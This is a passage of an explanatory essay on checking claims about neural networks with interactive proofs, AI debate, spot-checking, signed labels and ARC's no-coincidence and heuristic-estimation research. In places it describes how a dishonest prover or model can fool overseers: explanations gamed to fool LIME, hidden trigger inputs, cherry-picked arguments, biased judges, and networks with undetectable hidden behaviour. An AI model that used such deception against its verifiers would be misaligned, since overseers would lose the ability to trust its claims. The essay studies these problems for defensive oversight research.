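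Some such systems already exist for neural networks. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites cryptographic proofs that a network produced a given output, first for image networks and later for large language models. These proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing about the confidential data beyond the truth of the claim. Another system, ZkAudit, proves the results of audits on private models and training data.

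An explanation algorithm is also an ordinary program, so the same methods should work for it. A company could commit to its model, run LIME on it with a stated random seed, and publish the explanation with a proof that LIME returned exactly that output. The company could not then edit the explanation or run LIME on a more benign model instead.

Such a proof would not show that the explanation is faithful, because it would be just as valid for a biased classifier built to fool LIME. To establish faithfulness, the claim has to include it, for example as "on these 10,000 inputs, the circuit's output differs from the network's by less than 0.1 on average". A prover could prove this in the same way, since it is also a calculation.

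### Why an oracle breaks the classical proof

The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The proof rewrites logic as polynomials, so that "a and b" becomes ab and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These formulas give the right values when a and b are 0 or 1, and the verifier also needs their values at other points. In the sumcheck example, it had to evaluate g at (10, 7), although the sum only covered points where x and y were 0 or 1.

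Suppose the computation includes the question "is this text medical?" and a doctor serves as the oracle. A computer stores the text as a string of zeros and ones, but the verifier would have to ask about strings with other values, such as one whose first entry is 10 and whose second is 7. No text corresponds to such a string. The doctor could make up answers, but they would almost certainly not fit a polynomial of low degree, so the protocol would fail.

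A result relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chen and colleagues quote a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement seems right for claims that rest on human judgment, but too strong for claims that a program can check completely, such as the arithmetic of self-proving models.

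### Two provers with opposing claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One prover, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. They narrow their disagreement until it concerns a single step that a human judge can check.

With debaters of unlimited computing power, debate can settle the same questions as interactive proofs, those in PSPACE, and this result does relativise. Any such question can be restated as whether Alice can win a game whatever Bob plays. They take turns choosing moves, starting with Alice, and she wins if the moves make a final formula true. The judge evaluates the formula once, for the moves they chose. The formula contains only real questions about real texts, so the judge can put them to an oracle.

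In the medical feature example, Bob only has to name one document that breaks the rule. The judge runs the network on that document, reads it, and decides whether it breaks the rule. If one document in a million is an exception, random sampling would need millions of documents to find one with high probability.

Debate can also settle an exact count. Suppose Alice claims that the description is wrong on 38,000 of the million documents, and Bob says the true number is 61,000. The debate goes like this:

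1. Alice splits the list into two halves and gives a count for each, say 19,000 and 19,000, which must add up to her total.
2. Bob agrees about the first half but says that the second contains 42,000 errors.
3. Alice splits the disputed half in two and gives new counts, and Bob again picks a part where her count is wrong.
4. After 20 splits, a single document remains. Alice says the description is right about it, and Bob says it's wrong.
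5. The document is a plot summary of a hospital drama, and the feature is active on it. The judge decides that this is not a medical text, so Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of her two counts must be false at every split, so a well-informed Bob can always trace the error to a single document. If her total is true and she gives true counts throughout, Bob can't reach a document on which she is wrong. The judge reads one document in either case.

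Debate shifts the work to the debaters. To find the false half, Bob must know the correct count for each half, which means predicting the judge's verdict on a million documents. The original theory allows this because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which requires both debaters to run in polynomial time but handles fewer kinds of problem.

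Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out another problem with arguments whose claims rest on layers of sub-claims. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but the debaters' work still grows with the whole tree of sub-claims. If each claim has 99 sub-claims and the tree has five levels of them, the bottom level contains about 9.5 billion.

### Flaws that neither side can find

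In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more serious problem for debaters with limited computing power. A debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice claims that a network never produces a certain harmful output on any 100-bit input. She splits this into two sub-claims, one for inputs that start with 0 and one for inputs that start with 1, then splits each of those by the second bit, and so on. One input does trigger the harmful output, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. At every step, one of Alice's two sub-claims is false, and Bob has to guess which one. His chance of reaching the trigger is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

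Alice doesn't need to know about the trigger either, so questioning her won't reveal it. The judge sees Bob lose, just as Bob would if the network were safe. If the judge trusts such debates, he will accept false claims, but if he rejects every argument of this kind, he will also reject true ones. Giving Alice and Bob equal ability doesn't help, because neither can find the trigger.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Bob, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each sub-claim instead of having to locate the flaw, and Alice chooses where the debate continues. The protocol works if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the sub-claims don't change the conclusion. The argument about the trigger is not stable, because its conclusion depends on a single input out of 2¹⁰⁰. Prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscated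 arguments by excluding unstable arguments like this one, so it can't establish the claim about the trigger even when that claim is true.

UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists several other open problems with the protocol. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by some factor, and the proof that a good estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The theory also assumes that everyone, including the estimator, knows the unstable parts of an argument, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

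Li and colleagues add that the protocol guarantees correct answers only on average over a distribution of questions. It also guarantees only that for every dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has some strategy that beats it, possibly a different one each time. The definition of soundness rules out this weaker order of quantifiers.

### Penalising fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same class of stable arguments with a stronger guarantee. In each round:

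1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her original claim.
2. Bob calculates how easily a few false answers could reverse the conclusion. If it is too easy, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher probability for answers that matter more, and the next round is about that sub-claim.

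After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the sub-claim that remains.

Suppose an account of a network rests on 99 experiments and counts as true if most of them support it. Alice says 66 do. If the account is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26 percent chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about the experiments. But if Alice says only 50 support the account, a single false answer would reverse the conclusion, and his chance could be as low as 2 percent.

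Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this fragility. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight across all sub-claims, and Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, when Alice claims 66 supporting experiments, and 50 when she claims 50. If a claim requires all of its n sub-claims to be true, ρ is n.

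Over d rounds, Bob follows a falsehood all the way to the judge with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ at most 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 runs would then catch a false claim 99 percent of the time, with one human judgment per run at most, compared with 9.5 billion sub-claims in the full tree. If Alice's claim is true and she answers every question correctly, she wins every run, so the repetitions don't harm completeness. (This assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.)

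Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. If ρ is at least 4 at every step of a five-level tree, and no question appears twice, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least about 1,000 judgments. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and an honest Bob helps it, though Bob's questions to the oracle count toward the total. A checker that asks fewer questions must neglect some parts of the tree, and some set of answers in those parts would always reverse the conclusion.

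For the argument about the trigger, ρ is only 2 at each step, because each claim rests on two sub-claims. But the argument has 100 levels, so Bob would need about 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

Bob needs much less ability here than in the original debate. He has to understand the rule that combines the answers, but he doesn't have to know which answers are false. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, a short trusted program could probably replace him. The protocol would then need no second AI system, and it would be sound against any Alice.

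### What debate assumes

In most forms of debate, Bob has to do more than follow a program. According to Chen and colleagues, debate assumes that training gives both AI systems the right incentives to debate, that the systems have the same abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that the last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

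Soundness against every prover therefore becomes soundness against every Alice who faces a capable and honest Bob. This guarantee is weaker, and the auditor has to check that Bob meets the condition. If a company trains both debaters from the same model, they will probably be equally capable, but they may miss the same exceptions. If someone else supplies Bob, he may be the weaker debater.

The judge is another weak point, because the debaters choose which question reaches the judge. Suppose the judge tends to mistake summaries of hospital dramas for medical texts. Alice can then give false answers only about such summaries, so that when Bob correctly objects, the judge sides with her. A judge who is right on 99 percent of ordinary documents could be wrong on nearly all of those that decide debates. UK AISI lists protection against this kind of systematic human error as an open problem.

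### What a single prover cannot do

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid these assumptions by using a single prover, but an earlier theorem limits this approach. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations with a random oracle, the verifier in any single-prover protocol needs a number of oracle queries roughly proportional to the number of steps, which is about as many as it would need to run the computation itself. The result holds for any number of rounds, even if soundness is only computational.

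For example, suppose the claim is that the number of medical texts in the list is odd, when it is actually even. A dishonest prover can pick one document at random, pretend that the oracle gave the opposite answer for it, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would. This changes the count by one, which makes it odd. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle about that document. If it asks about 1,000 of the million documents, it misses the lie 99.9 percent of the time.

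In a debate, Bob would point to the document. A single prover can't play this role, since it is the one who is lying.

The theorem uses a random oracle, whose answers are independent of one another. Human judgment has more structure, since a doctor who calls one article about insulin medical will probably say the same of the next. The theorem therefore rules out a protocol that works for all oracles and all computations, but not protocols for special cases, two of which Chen and colleagues found.

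### Committing to the answers and spot-checking them

The first special case is a robust computation, whose outcome stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a program accepts the description of the medical feature if it is wrong on at most 3 percent of the list. If the true error rate is at most 1 percent or more than 5 percent, changing 2 percent of the judgments can't change the outcome, so ε is 0.02. (Between 1 and 5 percent the outcome may depend on fewer answers, so the claim needs a margin.)

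The computationally sound protocol has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and writes down every question to the oracle together with its answer.
2. It commits to this list with a hash tree, a short string that fixes every entry and lets the prover reveal single entries later.
3. It proves, with Kilian's protocol, that the program accepts if the oracle's answers are the ones on the list.
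4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, here 100. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

If at most 2 percent of the listed answers are wrong, robustness ensures the outcome is still right. If more than 2 percent are wrong, the list passes all 100 checks with probability at most 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that a single run has a soundness error of at most 1/2, and repeating the run reduces that error.

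Without the commitment, the prover could wait to see which 100 documents the verifier picks, answer truthfully about those, and base its claim on false answers about the rest.

Chen and colleagues replace the hash tree with a checksum, a string much shorter than the list, to get soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. Many lists share the same checksum, but no two of them are both close to the true list. This matters when later questions depend on earlier answers. For instance, the first question might be whether a text is medical, and the second, asked only if it is, whether it discusses dosage. Without a checksum, a prover could prepare several slightly different sets of first-stage answers, each leading to different second-stage questions, and choose one after seeing what the verifier asks.

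### One query for a low-degree oracle

In the other special case, the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. It then proves that the program accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier draws a random point u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u). The verifier asks the oracle only G(u) and checks that the answer is F(u).

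One false answer among a million makes F differ from the true polynomial at almost every point, as with the straight lines in sumcheck, so a single random query almost certainly exposes it. However, G(u) usually doesn't correspond to a real question, so a person can't answer it. It can instead be computed from a database of answers, because a standard construction extends any table of zeros and ones to a low-degree polynomial. If doctors have already labelled the million documents, their labels could serve as an oracle for G, though someone the verifier trusts would still have to evaluate the extended table correctly.

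The table gives the resources that the four protocols require, omitting constants and small factors. The statistical protocols have a soundness error of 2^−σ, d is the number of stages at which later questions depend on earlier answers, and D is the depth of the computation.

| Type of computation | Soundness | Verifier's oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | statistical | σ/ε | D |
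| Robust, later questions depend on answers | statistical | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, either kind | computational | 1/ε | constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | computational | 1 | logarithmic |

For a fixed ε, a billion documents require essentially the same number of queries as a million. In the statistical protocols, however, the verifier's running time still grows with ε times the number of judgments.

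These protocols are theoretical so far. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, along with the question of which realistic tasks are robust. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people can't specify.

For a simple average of judgments, these protocols offer little over testing the description on random documents. They are more useful when the judgments feed into a longer calculation that the verifier can't repeat, or when each answer determines the next question.

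An honest prover may also struggle to pass. In the theory it can query the oracle as often as it likes, but nobody will answer a million questions, so in practice an AI system would have to predict most of the human answers. If it gets 1 percent of them wrong, 100 spot checks will reveal at least one mistake 63 percent of the time, so the verifier would have to allow a few mismatches and make more checks.

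### Which explanation claims are robust

Claims about average agreement are robust if they have a margin. A few wrong answers would not overturn the claim that "the description matches the judge on about 97 percent of documents", or the claim that "most experts find this account consistent with the experiments" if the majority is large. Without a margin, even an average can depend on one answer, as when Alice claims exactly 50 of 99 experiments.

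The original claim, that the feature is active on medical texts *and no others*, is not robust. A single exception, such as a hospital drama, makes it false, so ε would have to be below one in a million. By the formula, the verifier would then need more than two million spot checks on a list of a million documents, which is more work than reading the whole list. Exact counts have the same problem, as does any safety claim that a single hidden trigger would refute. The prover can easily prove the opposite claim, that an exception exists, by showing the document.

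Some claims fall in between. Suppose an account is true only if the feature's most strongly activating text is medical and most of 99 experiments also support the account. The judgment about that text can reverse the conclusion, so the claim isn't robust in the sense of Chen and colleagues, who count all answers equally. But the measure Li and colleagues use depends on how much each answer matters. If Alice claims that 66 experiments support the account, ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob picks the decisive text about one time in five. So an argument can include a few decisive judgments as long as everyone can see which they are.

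Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, to reduce random mistakes in judgment. UK AISI warns, however, that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, so most judges may make the same mistake. Spot checks can't detect a shared mistake, because they compare the prover's answers with the oracle's, and in this case the oracle is wrong.

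### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues describe another way to check claims that allow no exceptions. The oracle digitally signs each answer with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. In the example, a doctor would sign a label for each of the million documents. The prover then proves that it has a validly signed label for every document and that the feature is active on exactly the ones labelled medical. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so classical methods can handle the whole claim, and the prover would have to forge a signature without the secret key to hide even one exception.

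The verifier has to trust the doctor to sign only genuine judgments and keep the key secret, but it doesn't need an honest opponent, a robust claim or a low-degree oracle. Soundness is computational and relies on a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions.

The proof can also keep the documents private, which would matter if they were patient records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this privacy is impossible in general without signatures or some other special structure, even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation. In their example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The verifier can't ask for a test without naming the molecule. Debate has the same problem, and if both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it.

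Signatures don't reduce the human labour, since the doctor still has to read all one million documents. But the labels don't depend on the network, so researchers could use the same collection to check descriptions of thousands of features in many models. As with any fixed test set, the guarantee covers only the documents in the collection.

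## True claims that may have no checkable explanation

Every checker so far depends on an honest prover being able to give evidence when its claim is true. For some true claims, there may be no evidence short enough to check. One possible example is the claim from the debate example that a network produces no harmful output on any 100-bit input. A single bad input would refute it, but the obvious way to confirm it is to test all 10³⁰ or so inputs.

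NP is the class of claims that have short, quickly checkable proofs when true, and coNP is the class of claims that have short, quickly checkable refutations when false. Most theorists believe the two classes differ. If they do, any fast checker that reads a written explanation and never accepts a false claim must reject some true claims in coNP, whatever explanation the prover submits. Interactive proofs avoid this limit in principle, since IP = PSPACE covers these claims too. But the honest prover may have to compute sums over all 10³⁰ inputs, which nobody can do.

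### The no-coincidence conjecture

A slightly weaker kind of soundness might allow every true claim to have an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it, because a surplus of 3s would need a reason and they see no sign of one.

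ARC turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier, given a circuit and an advice string (the explanation), meets two conditions:

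- Completeness: for every circuit with the property, there is an advice string of polynomial length that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, there is no advice string that the verifier accepts.

The property is surprising even for a small circuit. With n = 5, the circuit has 15 bits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs as if at random, each of these has a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that also ends in five zeros, so about 32 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about (1 − 1/32)¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 1 in 10¹⁴. In general, 2²ⁿ inputs each have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, and the chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ).

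At n = 20, this is about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC's method for generating random circuits can produce only about 10^70,000 different circuits of that size, so not even one should have the property by chance. Yet such circuits exist. One example flips every bit, which turns final zeros into final ones, and a prover can state this in an advice string. The conjecture is in effect that every circuit with the property has some structure of this kind that a prover can describe briefly.

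Random testing can't replace the advice. A typical random circuit breaks the rule on one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs, so at n = 50 a tester would need about 10¹⁵ tries to find an exception. ARC dropped an earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a verifier could have ignored the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs instead.

### Soundness for most circuits

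The soundness condition holds for every advice string, so it doesn't depend on the prover's honesty or computing power. But it holds for only 99 percent of circuits, whereas ordinary soundness holds for every false claim. On the other 1 percent, the verifier may accept a false claim every time.

Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. The verifier has to accept every circuit with the property. If it can't distinguish these circuits from the other 63 percent, it has to accept those too, even though the claim is false for them.

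The verifier's acceptance shows only that the circuit has a structure that might give it the property. A prover usually can't deceive the verifier about a randomly drawn circuit, but a prover who also designs the circuit can choose one for which the deception works.

Replacing 99 percent with 100 would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also thinks is false. In *a computational no coincidence principle*, a copy of the post with readers' comments, one reader proposed getting closer to 100 by having the verifier translate the circuit into a second one and require advice for both. The translation preserves the property in circuits that have it and turns every wrongly accepted circuit into another circuit that lacks it, so the verifier has a second chance to reject. If the verifier rejects at least a tenth of the translations of wrongly accepted circuits each time, 22 rounds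 reduce the error from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

This depends on an unproven assumption that the share of new rejections never falls below some fixed level. It could also require an enormous amount of computation. If each translation squared the length of the circuit, 22 rounds would raise that length to the power of about four million. Some wrongly accepted circuits may also remain for a hostile designer to use, however many rounds the verifier runs.

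### The version for neural networks

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Aaronson asks the same question about neural networks. The network has random weights, takes 2n bits and returns n numbers. The surprising property is that every input gives at least one positive number, and an output with only negative numbers represents a disaster. Since each number is negative about half the time, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs again has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property.

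The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) also requires a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent, which isn't true of all random networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) calculate how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer in very wide networks. With the common activation function max(0, s), a correlation of 0.5 grows to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers. A deep network of this kind responds to almost every input in the same way, so the property is not a great coincidence.

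If each unit subtracts about 0.4 from its output, the correlation instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and eventually to zero. The shift makes the unit's average output zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. Using an approximation from physics-style network theory, Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations vanish exactly when the unit is nonlinear and has this zero average.

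For random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that it is polynomially small for neural networks, and they think that making it exponentially small may require exponential width, which would be impractical.

Their formal conjecture also has a problem, because it gives the network n input bits instead of 2n. By the same estimate, about 37 percent of random networks would then have the property, so no verifier could accept all of those and still accept at most 1 percent of random networks. Aaronson's version with 2n bits avoids this.

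Even a proof of the corrected version would establish little about the networks people use. Trained networks are a tiny share of all possible weight settings, so a verifier could accept false claims about every trained network and still meet the soundness condition.

### The sceptics' case

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, though Aaronson is personally sceptical and suspects that networks with the property may usually have it for a reason too obscure for anyone to extract. The replies in *a computational no coincidence principle* acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

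One objection in the comments is that logicians already know of true statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long. ARC replies that a reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a convincing explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which remain unproven.

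Another reader argued that most facts about arbitrary programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, for instance, there may be no further reason. The reply is that such facts aren't surprising enough to need one. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 programs, and if each has a 1 percent chance of some behaviour, about ten will show it by luck. The circuit property, however, is so improbable that it should never occur by luck.

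This explains why ordinary brute facts aren't counterexamples, but it doesn't show that every circuit with the property has a short explanation. There is little direct evidence that every such circuit does. ARC generated small random circuits with the property and found that each had an obvious structure responsible for it, but large circuits have much more room for structure that nobody could describe briefly.

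A clear refutation of the conjecture would be hard to produce. If a sceptic proved that every circuit in some family has the property, a verifier could accept that proof as the advice. The sceptic would therefore need an indirect argument that some circuits have the property but no short advice, without identifying any. Since the conjecture follows from NP = coNP, refuting it would also prove that P and NP differ, which is the best-known open problem in the field.

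The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work.

### Best guesses from arguments

Such a verifier would accept arguments that make a claim plausible without proving it. ARC has also studied a numerical version called a heuristic estimator, a program that takes an exactly defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate based on them.

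Like a proof verifier, a heuristic estimator evaluates the arguments it receives and doesn't look for its own. If an argument proves that the quantity being estimated lies between two limits, the estimate must lie between them too. Soundness and completeness define exactly what counts as success for a proof verifier, but researchers have not yet agreed on equivalent conditions for estimators.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 computed scores are +1 and 480 are −1, random sampling would put the average at 0.04, assuming the other numbers are similar.

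A heuristic estimator starts by treating each score as an independent coin toss. The 1,000 known scores add up to 40, and it counts the rest as zero, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It changes its guess about the unseen scores only if it is given an argument for doing so. ARC wants this caution because training may have shaped a network to look good on exactly the inputs that people test.

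### Cherry-picked arguments

The same caution makes a heuristic estimator easy to mislead. Suppose a sum has 50 terms equal to +1 and 50 equal to −1, so the total is zero. With no arguments, the estimator correctly guesses zero. A prover who has seen every term then reveals ten of the positive ones. The estimator adds 10 for these and nothing for the other 90, so its estimate becomes 10. If the prover reveals all 50 positive terms, the estimate becomes 50.

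Checking the arguments one by one doesn't help, because every value the prover reveals is correct, just as the bank's reason for rejecting the loan was true but selective. A proof verifier isn't misled by selective evidence, because from ten positive terms it can conclude only that the total lies between −80 and 100, which is true however the prover chose them.

The estimator could choose the ten terms itself. If it chose at random, all ten would be positive only about once in 1,700 attempts. Random choice works for a plain sum, but it ignores what the prover knows. The estimator accepts advice because a prover may be able to point out structure that random checks would miss.

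A second prover could reveal ten negative terms, bringing the estimate back to zero. As in debate, this requires an opponent who can find the missing arguments. In a network, these may be much harder to find than a −1 in a list.

ARC has also tried to define good estimators as those whose errors nobody can predict. In one version, the errors must average to zero over many problems when the estimator receives a given set of arguments. An estimator can meet this condition on random sums if someone fixes the ten positions in advance, but it can still overestimate every time if the prover picks the positions after seeing the terms. ARC rejected this version because it ran into obstacles even on simple problems, not because of this weakness. How to define unpredictable errors remains an open question. None of these remedies is known to work in general against a prover who selects arguments to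 mislead.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since taken up a more concrete aim, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network's average output, such as the probability that a random input leads to a catastrophe. The principle states that every type of network has an estimator that, given suitable advice for each setting of the weights, does at least as well as random sampling in about the same computing time. The advice may be roughly as long as the weights. If there is time for 10,000 runs of the network, for example, the estimator's typical error must be at most a hundredth of the spread in the network's outputs.

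The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Advice about structure could make the probabilities of rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each holding for one input in a million. If the advice establishes that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply their probabilities and get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

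Bad advice could be just as harmful. Suppose the prover falsely says that the three conditions are independent, when they all hold together for one input in a billion. The estimate is then a billion times too low. A service with ten million requests a day would expect a catastrophe about every 100 days, but the estimate would predict one in some 270 million years. Three million samples would almost certainly contain no sign of the error.

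The principle is only that good advice exists for every network, so it doesn't cover this case. In interactive-proof terms, it is a completeness condition without a soundness condition.

In the first version of ARC's principle, the advice could state the answer and the estimator could repeat it. ARC closed this loophole by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring good estimates on average over random contexts. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for the advice to list an answer for each, so the advice has to contain something more general. The random context works like the verifier's random point in sumcheck, since the prover has to write the advice before anyone draws the context. But advice that is wrong about only a few contexts may still meet the requirement, because it concerns an average.

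*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* lists three settings in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to match sampling: random networks, worst-case networks with the best possible advice, and trained networks. In the last setting, a second algorithm monitors the training run, including all its random choices, and builds the advice as the network trains. ARC wants this algorithm's running time to be at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The advice would then come from a program that an auditor could inspect, rather than from a prover who can choose what to reveal.

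### Networks that hide their behaviour

ARC's interest in the training run comes partly from cryptography. According to Aaronson, Shafi Goldwasser and others argued in a 2022 paper that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect from the weights. He adds that other researchers have recently raised technical problems with the paper and that the matter needs further work.

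If such networks exist, they limit every efficient checker that works from the weights alone. When no efficient inspector can tell a clean network from one with a hidden behaviour, an efficient checker must accept both with almost the same probability. If it is sound and accepts the network with the hidden behaviour at most 1 percent of the time, it can accept the clean one only about 1 percent of the time. Soundness therefore reduces completeness, because the checker must almost always withhold approval from a harmless network that it can't distinguish from a harmful one.

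An explanation can change this if it contains information that the weights don't reveal. Whoever trained the clean network may have the data, code and random choices behind it. Someone who planted a hidden behaviour would have to forge such a record or hand over one that reveals the behaviour. The cryptographic proofs that establish what a program computed could, in principle, also confirm that a training run produced these weights, but the checker would still need a way to draw a conclusion about the network's behaviour from the record. It would not approve even a harmless network if the trainer kept no record or wouldn't share it.

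A full training record is also enormous, and nobody knows whether a short digest would always be enough. Aaronson discusses this question, which he learned from Eric Neyman of ARC, and suggests a possible counterexample based on the RSA encryption system. The "training data" is a very long number x, and the "trained model" is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a fixed b. An auditor wants the remainder for other bases, such as c. This is easy to compute from x but seems hard to compute from the model.

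A short digest exists. If N is 33, for example, the exponents x = 1,000,007 and x = 7 give the same remainder for every base that shares no factor with 33. But finding the 7 relies on knowing that 33 is 3 × 11. No one knows an efficient way to factor a large N on an ordinary computer, so the trainer could hold all of x and still be unable to produce the short digest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now considers it necessary to watch training, because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can hide everything except its inputs and outputs from any efficient observer. By 2026, ARC had an estimator that beats random sampling on average for one simple type of network with random weights, and it has launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks. Progress has been much slower on advice, where an estimator has to use structure that someone points out. ARC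 has yet to fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and according to the 2026 overview, continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, ARC's returning executive director says it is very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
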